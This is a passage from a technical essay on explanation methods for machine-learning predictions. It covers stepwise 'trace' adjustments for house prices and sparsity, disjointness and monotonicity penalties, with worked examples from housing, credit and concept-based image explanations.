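L = λ_F L_F + λ_S L_S + λ_D L_D + λ_M L_M + λ_E L_E

The first term, L_F = |f(x) − ỹ(x)|, is the gap between the model's prediction and the trace's value. The others make the trace easier to read:

- Sparsity (L_S) favours changing few attributes at each step.
- Disjointness (L_D) favours changing each attribute only once.
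- Monotonicity (L_M) penalises reversals in an attribute or in the price.
- Evenness (L_E) favours steps that change the price by similar amounts.

Without the penalties, a trace could change all six attributes a little at every step, and the reader couldn't tell which change affected the price. But raising any of the four weights made the explanations of house prices less faithful, by an amount that varied a good deal from weight to weight.

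The choice of penalties depends on what the steps are for. StEP, an earlier stepwise method that Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple Steps to Success*, is for people who want to reverse a decision, such as a refused loan. It divides the data into clusters and, for each one, suggests a direction of change towards the approved cases, usually giving nearby cases more weight. The applicant makes some of the suggested changes and asks for new directions, until the model approves the loan. Hamer and colleagues prove that their formula for the direction is the only one with six properties they consider desirable, including that small changes in the data don't cause large changes in the advice.

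StEP can end at any approved case, but its steps must be realistic because a person has to carry them out. People only read the steps of a trace, such as shrinking a house by 270 square feet, so a trace can put readability and faithfulness first, at the risk of passing through houses unlike any in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generative models, which learn how attributes occur together, could produce more plausible intermediate cases.

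### A $600,000 house, adjusted in three steps

The paper illustrates the interface with a trace from the $600,000 Comparable to the 106-year-old Subject. The two houses have the same age, build grade and number of bathrooms, so the trace contains only three changes.

| Step | Change | Adjustment | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
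| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| 3 | Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The three adjustments lower the price by $29,300 in total. (The listed amounts add up to −$29,200 because of rounding.) The model's prediction falls by $49,800, from $554,400 for the Comparable to $504,600 for the Subject, so the adjustments miss about $20,000 of that change. This gap makes the explanation unfaithful, because a reader who trusted the table would underestimate how much the differences between the two houses affect the model's prediction.

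The gap is larger for the second Comparable. Its adjustments lower the price by $47,700, while the model's prediction falls by $125,400. The weighted average of the two adjusted prices is $620,200, which satisfies Fannie Mae's rule because it lies between $570,700 and $662,300. However, the model's prediction is well below that range.

Part of that difference comes from the starting price. The table starts from the Comparable's sale price, which is $45,600 above the model's prediction for the same house. If the adjustments matched the model perfectly, the final price would be

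f(x_s) + (y_c − f(x_c))

This is the model's prediction for the Subject plus $45,600. Starting from the sale price may well give a better estimate of what the Subject would sell for, because it corrects an error that the model might make on both houses. But starting from $554,400 would explain the model's prediction more faithfully.

These figures are an illustration, not a test result. The tutorial for linear adjustments uses the same three amounts, which two different methods would be very unlikely to produce. The last step is also odd because it adds $44,800 for moving the house about 260 feet closer to downtown. The model may have a steep jump at that distance, or the trace may have assigned the amount to the wrong attribute. The model's predictions for the two intermediate houses would help settle this, but the interface doesn't show them.

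Some attribution methods avoid such gaps by design. Their attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the case and its prediction for a baseline, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls completeness. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the case, so the total must match by the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves this for paths that follow causal relationships between features, where the only remaining errors come from numerical approximation.

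A trace also follows a path, but it uses fitted weights in place of the model's own rates of change. Its amounts add up to the change in the trace, which equals the change in the model only if the two differ by the same amount at both ends. A designer could close the gap by asking the model for a prediction at every case and showing the differences:

(f(χ₁) − f(χ₀)) + (f(χ₂) − f(χ₁)) + … = f(x_s) − f(x_c)

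Each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The fitted formulas would then only help choose the cases. The penalties could still make the steps less informative, but the amounts would always add up to the change in the model's prediction.

### Results on five datasets

The modelling study covers five kinds of prediction in which people already reason from similar cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a model for each on 80% of the data.

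| Prediction | Attributes used | Model's mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in King County | 6 | $107,800 | 0.78 |
| Software developers' salaries | 6 | $22,000 | 0.68 |
| Energy use of buildings | 5 | 0.22 kWh | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity of cancer cells to drugs | 7 | 75.3 μM | 0.82 |
| Crop yields in Indian states | 7 | 157,000 tons | 0.98 |

They then compared the four explanations on three measures: error against the true value, unfaithfulness to the model, and the range from the lowest to the highest Comparable. The range uses adjusted values where the method adjusts them, and a narrow range is supposed to indicate greater certainty.

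For house prices, trace adjustments did best on all three measures and linear adjustments came next. Regression did about as poorly as averaging, which is unsurprising for a formula with seven unknowns and at most eight Comparables. Going from one Comparable to eight reduced every method's error and unfaithfulness. All the methods did worse when the Comparables were less similar to the Subject.

The results for salaries and crop yields followed the same pattern. For energy use, trace adjustments stayed about as good with more distant Comparables, while the other methods got worse. For drug sensitivity, distance had little effect on any method's accuracy or faithfulness, though it widened the range. Zhang and colleagues think that even the more distant Comparables in that dataset were similar enough to be useful. They present all these comparisons as smoothed curves without a table of values,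 so it is hard to tell how large the trace's advantage is.

The range is the least informative of the three measures. Adding a Comparable can't make it narrower, so the widening with more Comparables is partly arithmetic. A narrow range also doesn't mean that the estimate is right. All the traces for a Subject lead to the same house and are learned from the same model, so their estimates can be close together and still wrong.

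Averaging and regression use only the Comparables' sale prices, so there is no reason to expect them to reproduce the model's mistakes. Comparing the faithfulness of traces and linear adjustments is more useful, because both learn from the model. The trace still has an advantage, since its training extends to the Subject, while LIME learns from predictions near the Comparable and has to extrapolate to the Subject.

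The study also measures unfaithfulness only at the final estimate. In the toy example, a single straight line from $100,000 to $900,000 would have zero unfaithfulness, even though it overstates the price of the 2,000-square-foot house by $100,000. The study therefore provides good evidence that traces end closer to the model's prediction than linear adjustments do, but it doesn't test the intermediate prices that a reader sees when expanding the table.

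### No proven limit on the error

Zhang and colleagues do not prove that a trace's error stays below any particular amount, and they point to the complexity of the models as the reason. They suggest that future work could adapt existing results, including one by Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. That result concerns methods that learn many local explanations from one fixed sample of cases. It says that, with high probability,

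error on new cases ≤ error on the sample + a complexity term

The complexity term is smaller when the explanations are simple and the regions they cover overlap a lot, because each part of the sample then informs many explanations. For m cases, the overlap factor ranges from 1, when all the regions coincide, to √m, when none overlap. Near √m, the bound is too loose to be useful. Wider regions tighten the bound, but a simple explanation usually fits a wide region less well.

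It isn't obvious how to apply this to traces. Each trace belongs to one pair of houses and shares nothing with the others, so traces look more like the case without overlap. The main uncertainty is also different, because the error the penalties cause during training is probably a bigger problem than a shortage of data.

Results on approximating curves with straight lines fit the method better. If a model's slope along a stretch of length h changes at a rate of at most M, a straight line that matches the model at both ends is never off by more than Mh²/8. In the toy example, M is 200 and h is 1, which gives the maximum error of $25,000. But this bound holds only if the model is smooth and the trace matches it at every case, which the loss encourages but doesn't guarantee. Many accurate models of tabular data consist of decision trees, whose predictions jump, so no finite M exists for them.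 For such models, a designer has to check the gap at each case in the trace directly.

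## Sparsity: showing fewer features and fewer changes

The trace from the $600,000 house to the Subject is easy to follow because it changes only one attribute at each step. Designers add sparsity penalties to keep explanations this simple. These penalties count different things, and some don't count what the designer cares about.

### What can be sparse

Sparsity can be a property of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained the King County model on only six attributes to limit the reader's cognitive load, so no explanation of it can involve more than six. But a model with few features may still use all of them for every prediction.

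An explanation of one prediction can also be sparse, even if the model is large. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) call this decision sparsity in *Improving Decision Sparsity* and argue that it matters more to the people affected than the size of the whole model. A lender's model might use fifty variables, but if a long record of missed payments is enough to explain why it refused one applicant, that applicant has little reason to care about the other forty-nine.

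In a stepwise explanation, the changes at each step can be sparse too. A trace might change six attributes in total but need more steps so that the reader has to follow only one change at a time.

### Counting weights or adding up their sizes

The most direct measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero weights in an explanation, called the L0 norm, ‖w‖₀. The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For w = (5, 0, −2), the L0 norm is 2 and the L1 norm is 7. A designer can add either norm to the loss as a penalty or cap it.

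The L0 norm is closer to what a reader experiences, but it is hard to minimise. It drops by one when a weight reaches zero and otherwise stays flat, so an algorithm can't use its slope to decide which weights to shrink. In general, finding the best set of features means searching through combinations. There are 201,376 ways to choose five features out of 32, and about 100 trillion ways to choose five out of 1,652. The L1 norm falls steadily as a weight shrinks, so it is much easier to minimise.

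Gradient matching, which compares an explanation's weights with the model's rates of change g, shows what the L1 penalty does to each weight. The quantity to minimise is

Σ (wᵢ − gᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Each weight appears only in its own two terms, so the weights can be chosen one at a time. Suppose gᵢ is positive. A negative wᵢ would make both terms larger than they are at zero, so the best wᵢ is zero or more, and |wᵢ| is simply wᵢ. The derivative is then 2(wᵢ − gᵢ) + λ, which is zero at wᵢ = gᵢ − λ/2. If gᵢ is less than λ/2, that value would be negative, so the best choice is wᵢ = 0. The same argument works in mirror image when gᵢ is negative. Together, the cases give

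wᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ/2, 0)

The penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/2 and removes any weight smaller than that in magnitude. A penalty on squared weights would shrink each weight to gᵢ/(1 + λ) without removing any, because this value is zero only if gᵢ is zero.

For example, suppose the model's rates of change at some house are g = (5, 2, 0.5, −0.3) for living area, build grade, condition and age, in tens of thousands of dollars per standard deviation of the attribute. The table compares the L1 solution at two thresholds λ/2 with keeping the largest rates unchanged.

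| Method | Weights | Features kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, threshold 0.4 | (4.6, 1.6, 0.1, 0) | 3 | 0.57 |
| L1 penalty, threshold 0.6 | (4.4, 1.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.06 |
| Keep the three largest unshrunk | (5, 2, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0.09 |
| Keep the two largest unshrunk | (5, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.34 |

Most of the error in the L1 solutions comes from shrinking the weights that remain. At the threshold of 0.6, dropping condition and age adds 0.34 to the error, and shrinking the other two weights adds another 0.72. The unshrunk explanation with two features is more faithful than the L1 explanation with three. Shrinkage also distorts small weights more than large ones. It understates the effect of living area by 12% and the effect of build grade by 30%, so a reader would misjudge their relative importance.

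The usual remedy is to use the L1 penalty only to choose the features, then refit their weights without it. In this example, refitting changes the weights from (4.4, 1.4, 0, 0) to (5, 2, 0, 0) and reduces the error from 1.06 to 0.34. LIME (2016) lets the designer set a maximum number of features, and its original version chose them with an L1 penalty before refitting their weights.

Refitting can't correct a bad choice of features. In gradient matching, the L1 penalty always keeps the features with the largest rates, which is the best choice for that number of features. In function matching, features that carry similar information can substitute for each other, so the penalty may not keep the best set. If living area and number of bathrooms usually rise together, the penalty may keep one when the best two-feature explanation would include the other.

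The L1 penalty also depends on the units of the attributes. A rate of $300 per square foot is the same as $300,000 per thousand square feet, but the penalty on the second is a thousand times larger. Designers therefore need to put the attributes on a common scale first, as the example does.

### Capping the number of features

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) set a hard cap on the number of non-zero weights and measure the error that remains. They turn every attribute into yes/no features, coded as +1 or −1. An explanation is a list of weights, at most k of them non-zero, whose sum for the case being explained must equal the model's output exactly, a requirement they call anchoring. In one of their examples, a model outputs an interest rate of 8% for a borrower. With k = 2, the explanation is that low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

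They use two measures of error, both averaged over cases z near the case x. Fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))², a form of function matching. Relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only the nearby cases that the explanation treats as equivalent to x, meaning that w·z = w·x. For a yes/no decision, it is the share of these cases in which the model decides differently than it does for x. This is close to the test that Sullivan's account of idealisation suggests.

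Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using ten cases from each dataset and at most five non-zero weights per explanation. On California house prices, the fidelity error was 0.020. Since the outputs run from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a typical gap of about 14% of the price range. That is a large error for explaining a price, although many of the nearby cases were quite different from the original, with about 27% of their yes/no features flipped.

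Another experiment replaced the cap on the number of weights with a cap on their total absolute size. On the same house prices, this reduced the fidelity error to 0.012, or about 11% of the range, but the explanations were no longer short. Across the datasets, the average number of non-zero weights ranged from 13 to about 1,413. The size cap was probably too loose to remove many features, because it allowed a total of 5 when the outputs never exceed 1. A tighter cap would have given shorter explanations with more shrinkage. The comparison shows that limiting the total size to k is a poor substitute for limiting the number of weights to k, but not that L1 penalties fail in general.

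Koriche and colleagues enforce the cap directly with two algorithms. The first, an exact solver, proved its answer optimal for every case in datasets with up to 69 yes/no features, but for only 2 of 60 cases in datasets with 149 or more before reaching a two-minute limit. The second, iterative hard thresholding, takes a small step to reduce the error, keeps the k largest weights, restores the anchoring, and repeats, much like keeping the largest rates unshrunk in the four-number example. This method took about a tenth of a second, and its average fidelity error matched the exact solver's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the other four. So the difficulty of searching through combinations is a weaker argument for the L1 penalty than it might seem.

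LIME was also limited to five weights, but none of its 160 explanations matched the model's output for the case being explained. It often had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver because it did not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. Its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. For credit approvals, the model's decision differed in 4.3% of the cases that LIME's explanation treated as equivalent, compared with 0.7% for the exact solver. Two explanations with the same number of features can therefore rank differently on different measures of faithfulness, and a designer who compares only fidelity could choose the one that misstates the prediction being explained.

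On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the cap on the number of weights from one to eight, relevance error fell with each additional weight for both of their algorithms. LIME's error did not always fall, and on data about re-arrest, its error with eight weights was about four times the exact solver's. Koriche and colleagues also varied the number of nearby cases used for fitting, from 100 to 100,000. Their algorithms stopped improving at 1,000 to 5,000 cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining error is that of a five-weight linear formula. More queries to the model can't reduce it, so it is a fairly direct measure of the faithfulness lost to the constraint.

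One weakness is that the method generates nearby cases by flipping each yes/no feature independently, even though several features can describe the same attribute, such as four brackets for the size of a house. Some cases must therefore fall into two brackets at once or into none, and these impossible cases may account for part of the measured error.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, limit the number of features shown and average the model's predictions over the values that the hidden features are likely to have, given the ones shown. They choose the features for which this average most strongly supports the model's decision. Logic-based methods instead require the decision to stay the same for every possible value of the hidden features, so they often have to show many features. The team found that accepting a slightly weaker guarantee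 can make explanations simpler.

### Counting the factors behind a decision

The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) measures sparsity without fitting any weights. Sun and colleagues define it as the smallest number of features that must change to a reference case's values to reverse a yes/no decision. The reference is a typical case with the opposite outcome, such as the average approved borrower.

In one example from the paper, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high school education. If changing "rents" to "owns" alone makes the model predict low risk, the SEV is 1. Three features give 2³ = 8 combinations of original and reference values, and the six house attributes would give 64.

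Since the reversed decision comes from the model itself, the explanation is exactly faithful about that one change, but sparsity can make the change less realistic. Sun and colleagues point out that the SEV tends to be small when the reference is far from the applicant, because one very large change can replace several small ones. For example, an explanation might tell a 21-year-old with three years of credit history that 15 years of history would have led to approval. This is short and correct, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at the age of six.

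Some methods look for references close to the applicant and explanations that resemble real cases. One approach sorts the cases with the opposite outcome into clusters and uses the centre of the nearest cluster. This brings the reference closer but can increase the number of changes. Another approach moves the reference slightly to reduce the number of changes. For one applicant in a credit dataset, the average reference required three changes and the adjusted one required two. A decision tree method required only one change, which was to raise the share of accounts with no late payments from 90% to 100%. The tree method uses each group of cases with the opposite decision as a possible reference, so it can search directly for the fewest changes.

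An SEV can be 1 even when no single factor dominates. Suppose a bank lends only on houses that the King County model values above $500,000. The 106-year-old house, at $504,600, barely qualifies, so a small change in almost any attribute might reverse the decision. A house valued at $900,000 might need four changes, even if living area accounts for most of its price. The SEV depends partly on how close a case is to the threshold, so it is more useful for explaining a decision than for describing how the model calculates a value.

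### When adding concepts stops helping

For concept-based explanations of image classifiers, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, distinguish sparsity, where few concepts are active in each prediction, from parsimony, where there are few concepts in total. They measure sparsity as the share of concept scores near zero. Their method averaged 64% over four datasets, the highest of the six methods they compared. But it used 100 concepts, so about 36 were active in a typical image. A reader could hardly keep track of that many, so the number of active concepts is more informative than the share.

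The method was also the most faithful of the six, measured by how well a simple classifier could recover the model's predictions from the concept scores. LIME was nearly as sparse, at 55%, but scored 0.16 for faithfulness, compared with 0.72 for this method. These differences are weak evidence of how much sparsity reduces faithfulness, because the methods differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect requires changing the number of concepts within one method.

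Kumar and Ahuja did this for seven methods on a classifier with about a hundred object categories, using their linear measure of faithfulness. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as they found more concepts, and both soon levelled off. Four others improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure of error. Sparse autoencoders, neural networks trained to describe a model's internal state with a few active units, improved at first and then fluctuated.

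This is compatible with the argument that a looser limit can never raise the lowest achievable unfaithfulness, because that argument concerns the best explanation of each size, and most of these methods don't search for it. They look for concepts that can rebuild the classifier's internal representation of an image, and usually use images from a single category to do so. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that relying on one category makes the concepts unreliable for images from others. An extra concept can therefore help to rebuild the representation without bringing the predictions closer to the classifier's.

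Kumar and Ahuja recommend the point where improvement levels off as a natural choice for the number of concepts, instead of arbitrary defaults such as 10 or 25. This avoids concepts that add nothing, but the explanation may still not be faithful at that point. With five concepts per category, the best method, sparse autoencoders, assigned 19.5% of the predicted probability to the wrong categories, and HU-MCD assigned 38.4%. A designer still has to check whether the remaining error is acceptable.

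Counting concepts can also understate an explanation's complexity. In MCD and HU-MCD, each concept can cover several directions in the classifier's internal representation, while in most of the other methods it covers only one. Five concepts that each cover several directions can hold more information than five that each cover one, and may be harder to understand. Counting chart features has the same problem, because a curve and a straight line each count as one feature but contain different numbers of visual chunks.

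### Sparse steps in a trace

For traces, Zhang and colleagues apply the L1 norm to the changes in the attributes. Their sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of all the changes between neighbouring cases:

L_S = Σ_τ ‖χ_τ − χ_{τ−1}‖₁

In the four-number example, an L1 penalty set some weights to zero. Here it works differently, because the trace has to start at the Comparable and end at the Subject. For any one attribute, the changes must add up to the difference between the two houses. By the triangle inequality,

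Σ_τ |χ_τ − χ_{τ−1}| ≥ |χ_T − χ₀|

The two sides are equal when the attribute never backtracks. Every trace without backtracking therefore has an L_S equal to the L1 distance between the two houses, no matter how it divides the changes among the steps.

In the trace from the $600,000 house, for example, living area falls by 0.27 thousand square feet, condition rises by 1 point, and distance to downtown falls by 0.05 miles, for a total of 1.32. The table compares three ways to make these changes in three steps. Its last column gives the disjointness penalty, the highest number of times any one attribute changes.

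| Route | L_S | Total adjustments | Disjointness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at each step | 1.32 | 3 | 1 |
| A third of every change at each step | 1.32 | 9 | 3 |
| All three changes in the first step | 1.32 | 3 | 1 |

L_S is the same for all three routes, so it can't by itself favour making one change at a time, but it does penalise backtracking. If a trace shrank the house to 800 square feet and then enlarged it to 910, living area would contribute 0.49 to the penalty instead of 0.27.

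When Zhang and colleagues raised the sparsity weight λ_S on the King County data, the number of adjustments fell and unfaithfulness rose. The most likely reason is that, without the penalty, training would produce traces that backtrack. Suppose the faithfulness term pushes an intermediate house's living area outside the range between the values for the houses before and after it in the trace. The sparsity penalty pushes it back only as far as the nearer of those two values. The living area can then stay there, which removes one adjustment. If so, the sparsity penalty works largely as a monotonicity penalty on the attributes, and it would do little for a trace that already moves steadily towards the Subject.

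The number of adjustments fell only slowly once λ_S passed 10, so Zhang and colleagues chose 10. They show the results as curves without listing the values, so it is hard to tell how many dollars of error each avoided adjustment adds. They report that large gains in readability sometimes came with only a small loss of faithfulness.

### Changing each attribute only once

For each attribute r, the disjointness penalty counts the steps at which the change is larger than a threshold δ, and then takes the highest count:

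L_D = max_r Σ_τ 1(|χ_τ⁽ʳ⁾ − χ_{τ−1}⁽ʳ⁾| > δ)

1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unlike L_S, this penalty distinguishes the route with nine adjustments from the two routes with three. But it gives the same value to changing one attribute at each step and changing all three in the first step. So neither penalty requires the one attribute per step that the interface shows. The evenness penalty discourages the route that leaves two steps empty, but it can also conflict with sparsity.

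A designer who wants only one attribute to change at each step could penalise that more directly, by multiplying the sizes of the changes for every pair of attributes within a step and adding up the products:

Σ_τ Σ_{r<q} |Δχ_τ⁽ʳ⁾| · |Δχ_τ⁽q⁾|

This sum is zero only if no step changes more than one attribute. It is 0, 0.11 and 0.33 for the routes in the table, from top to bottom. The sum changes gradually as the attributes do, so gradient descent can reduce it. A designer would need to combine it with the disjointness penalty, since a trace could change one attribute at a time and still change the same attribute again later.

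The disjointness count, by contrast, moves in whole steps. If δ is 0.05, changes of 0.09 and 0.08 each count as one, and the count drops only when the change falls to 0.05. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Gradient descent adjusts parameters according to slopes, and a slope of zero stays zero when multiplied by a larger λ_D, so raising this weight should have no effect on training if the formula is used exactly as written.

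Yet the weight clearly had an effect. As Zhang and colleagues raised λ_D, the number of adjustments fell and unfaithfulness rose, sharply once the weight passed 10, the value they again chose. Their code therefore probably replaces the count with a smooth approximation or uses it in some other way, such as to choose among several trained traces. They report using Adam, an optimiser that relies on gradients, but don't describe an approximation, and there seems to be no public code to check.

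A common approximation replaces each yes/no count with an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + exp(−(|Δχ| − δ)/s))

s sets how gradual the curve is. With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.02, a change of 0.09 counts as 0.88 and a change of 0.02 as 0.18, so shrinking a change always lowers the penalty a little. A smaller s follows the true count more closely but brings back the flat stretches. Because s could affect the results as much as λ_D does, anyone trying to reproduce the sharp loss of faithfulness beyond 10 would need to know its value.

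Another problem with taking the highest count is that training can reduce the penalty only by simplifying the attribute that changes most often. If living area changes three times and condition twice, the penalty is 3, and removing one of the changes to condition leaves it at 3. Adding up the repeated changes over all the attributes would avoid this.

Disjointness unavoidably makes a trace less faithful for attributes with curved effects, and the loss is greatest when the effect is strongly curved. In the toy model 100x², a trace that may change living area only once has to be a single straight line, and its largest error is four times that of a trace with two changes. Disjointness causes no loss for attributes with straight-line effects.

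The five real estate professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked changing one attribute per step without returning to it, and one said this matched their actual workflow. Another would accept several adjustments to the same attribute if they showed a nonlinear effect in more detail. A designer could therefore penalise repeated changes less for attributes such as living area, whose effect in the model is nonlinear, than for attributes such as condition.

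Much of the sharp rise in unfaithfulness beyond 10 probably comes from training, where a heavy penalty outweighs the faithfulness term and leaves the weights badly fitted. The curve between two cases doesn't explain the rise, because the study measures unfaithfulness at the final estimate. A trace that changes each attribute once can still match the model at every case it passes through. If a step changes only living area, its weight can be the difference between the model's two predictions divided by the change in living area. Every other step works the same way, and the constants keep the stretches connected.

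Refitting would help here, as it does with the L1 penalty. The designer would use the penalties only to choose the intermediate houses, then calculate the size of each adjustment from the model's predictions for those houses. The trace would have just as few adjustments. The error between neighbouring houses would remain, but it matters only to a reader who wants the price of a house partway through a step. A one-point step in condition has no house partway through, because the data record condition in whole points.

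## Monotonicity: keeping the direction of change consistent

The trace from the $600,000 house to the Subject changes each attribute only once, so no attribute reverses direction. The price, however, falls to $523,200 when the house's size decreases, then rises to $570,700 as the condition and the distance to downtown change. Whether this trace counts as monotonic depends on whether the constraint applies to the attributes or to the price.

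### Effects, attributes and prices

One possibility is that a feature's effect always has the same sign. This is a property of a model, or of a stand-in for one. The effect of feature j is increasing if raising it never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other features:

f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, x_p) ≤ f(x₁, …, xⱼ′, …, x_p) whenever xⱼ ≤ xⱼ′

For a decreasing effect, the inequality between the outputs points the other way.

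The other two possibilities are properties of a trace. An attribute can change in only one direction from the Comparable to the Subject, so that living area, for example, never increases. The predicted price can also change in only one direction, so that either no step lowers it or no step raises it.

The price can change direction along a trace even if each attribute moves in only one direction and its effect on the price has the same sign throughout the model. In the example, a smaller living area lowers the price, while a better condition and a shorter distance raise it. If the trace makes these changes one at a time, the price must reverse direction at least once. A designer can avoid the reversal only by combining opposing changes in the same step, which reduces sparsity.

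Zhang and colleagues penalise reversals in attributes and in the price to avoid surprising readers with a change of direction. The psychological evidence on direction mostly concerns effects rather than attributes or the price.

### Do people learn one-way relations more easily?

Function learning is psychologists' term for learning how two quantities are related. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues give the example of an anaesthetist who has to predict how pain relief varies with dose.

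DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students to predict how much an unknown substance would arouse people. On each of 200 trials, a student saw the dose as a bar on a scale from 0 to 100, set a second bar to the predicted arousal on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct answer. All the training doses were between 30 and 70. For a third of the students, arousal rose with the dose in a straight line. For another third, it rose along an exponential curve that levelled off. For the rest, it followed a quadratic curve that peaked at a dose of 50 and then fell:

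y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

Early in training, the students learning the straight line made the smallest errors and those learning the quadratic made the largest. The correct answers for the quadratic ranged only from about 177 to 210, compared with 96 to 184 for the line, so a wider spread of answers can't explain why the quadratic was harder. By the end of training, the gap had closed and the average error was 2.4 units. The students did nearly as well on new doses from the same range, with no clear difference between the functions.

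Results varied more for doses below 30 and above 70. Everyone who had learned the line or the exponential continued it in the right direction. Of the 36 who had learned the quadratic, 29 continued the fall at both ends, five continued it only at the low end, and two didn't continue it at all. The group's average predictions were too high at both ends. In a second experiment, 24 students learned a similar quadratic without any hint that the two quantities were related, and made similar errors.

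DeLosh and colleagues note that several earlier studies also found that people learn monotonic functions faster than non-monotonic ones. Straightness seems to help too, since *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, found that people learned linear functions more easily than curved monotonic ones. The quadratic is curved and changes direction, so the fairest test of direction is to compare it with the exponential, but that comparison includes only one function of each kind. The thesis also found that people tended to fall back on their prior beliefs when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. A home buyer who expects larger houses to cost more might therefore overlook a range of sizes where the model's predicted price falls as size increases, and a monotonic explanation would reinforce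 the mistake.

These experiments support one-way effects only indirectly. The students had to infer the relation from separate answers, whereas a chart shows a turn directly, though the turn adds a visual chunk. But few buyers will study 200 examples, so the early trials, where the one-way functions had their advantage, are probably closer to how people use explanations. The experiments didn't test whether a price that falls and then rises along a trace confuses people.

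### What a one-way explanation can hide

Suppose a model prices five houses that differ only in age. For houses that are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 years old, it predicts prices of $400,000, $200,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. The newest and oldest houses cost the most. A designer who wants the effect of age to be increasing has to replace these prices with a sequence that never falls as age increases.

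The standard method is the pool adjacent violators algorithm. It goes through the values from left to right and keeps them in blocks. When a new value is lower than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives every member the mean. If the merged block is lower than the block before that, it merges those two as well.

| Next price | Comparison | Fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 4 |
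| 2 | Below 4, so merge | 3, 3 |
| 1 | Below 3, so merge | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 |
| 2 | Below 2.33, so merge | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 |
| 4 | Above 2.25, so start a new block | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 4 |

Two neighbouring blocks should be merged when their means, a and b, are in the wrong order, with a > b. Suppose the best fit gave them different values u < v. Then u would be below a or v would be above b. Moving that value slightly towards its block's mean would reduce the squared error without breaking the order, so the fit could not have been the best. The two blocks must therefore share a value, and their joint mean gives the smallest squared error.

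The absolute errors are 1.75, 0.25, 1.25, 0.25 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 0.7, or $70,000. The model's price falls by $300,000 over a house's first 50 years, but the explanation shows no fall. The explanation's price for the new house is $175,000 too low.

This fit is the best one for squared error. Unfaithfulness is a mean absolute error, so a designer should merge with medians instead of means. That gives 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, with a mean error of 0.6. No non-decreasing explanation can do better. Write g₁ for its price for the new house and g₃ for its price for the 50-year-old one. Since g₁ ≤ g₃,

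|4 − g₁| + |g₃ − 1| ≥ (4 − g₁) + (g₃ − 1) = 3 + (g₃ − g₁) ≥ 3

The errors on these two houses add up to at least 3, so the average error across all five houses is at least 0.6. The same argument works for any two cases that the model puts in the wrong order, so a designer can calculate a minimum error from the model's predictions before fitting anything.

Choosing the direction is a separate problem, because mean absolute error gives no reason to prefer either one here. The five prices are the same read backwards, so the sequence 4, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 also has an error of 0.7. Age never lowers the price under one explanation and never raises it under the other, and both are misleading. Allowing a single turning point would reduce the error to zero.

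### Models that rule out reversals

If all the effects in a model are one-way, an explanation with one-way effects does not hide any reversals. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes monotone boosting, which trains models like this, as increasingly standard in credit modelling, although simpler scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, and the monotone version restricts how each tree can split the data so that a prediction never moves in the forbidden direction.

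Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under monotonicity constraints. Koklev trained credit default models on five datasets using three boosting libraries, both with and without the constraints, and kept the data splits and tuning the same for both versions. Koklev constrained a feature only when the economic reasoning was clear. For example, more debt relative to income should never lower the predicted risk.

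The table gives averages over the three libraries. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so an increase means worse predictions.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
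| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The constraints reduce performance very little on the two largest datasets. On the Polish data, the loss is modest when measured by AUC but large when measured by Brier score. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so it can stay almost the same while the probabilities get much worse. A lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities would care about the Brier score.

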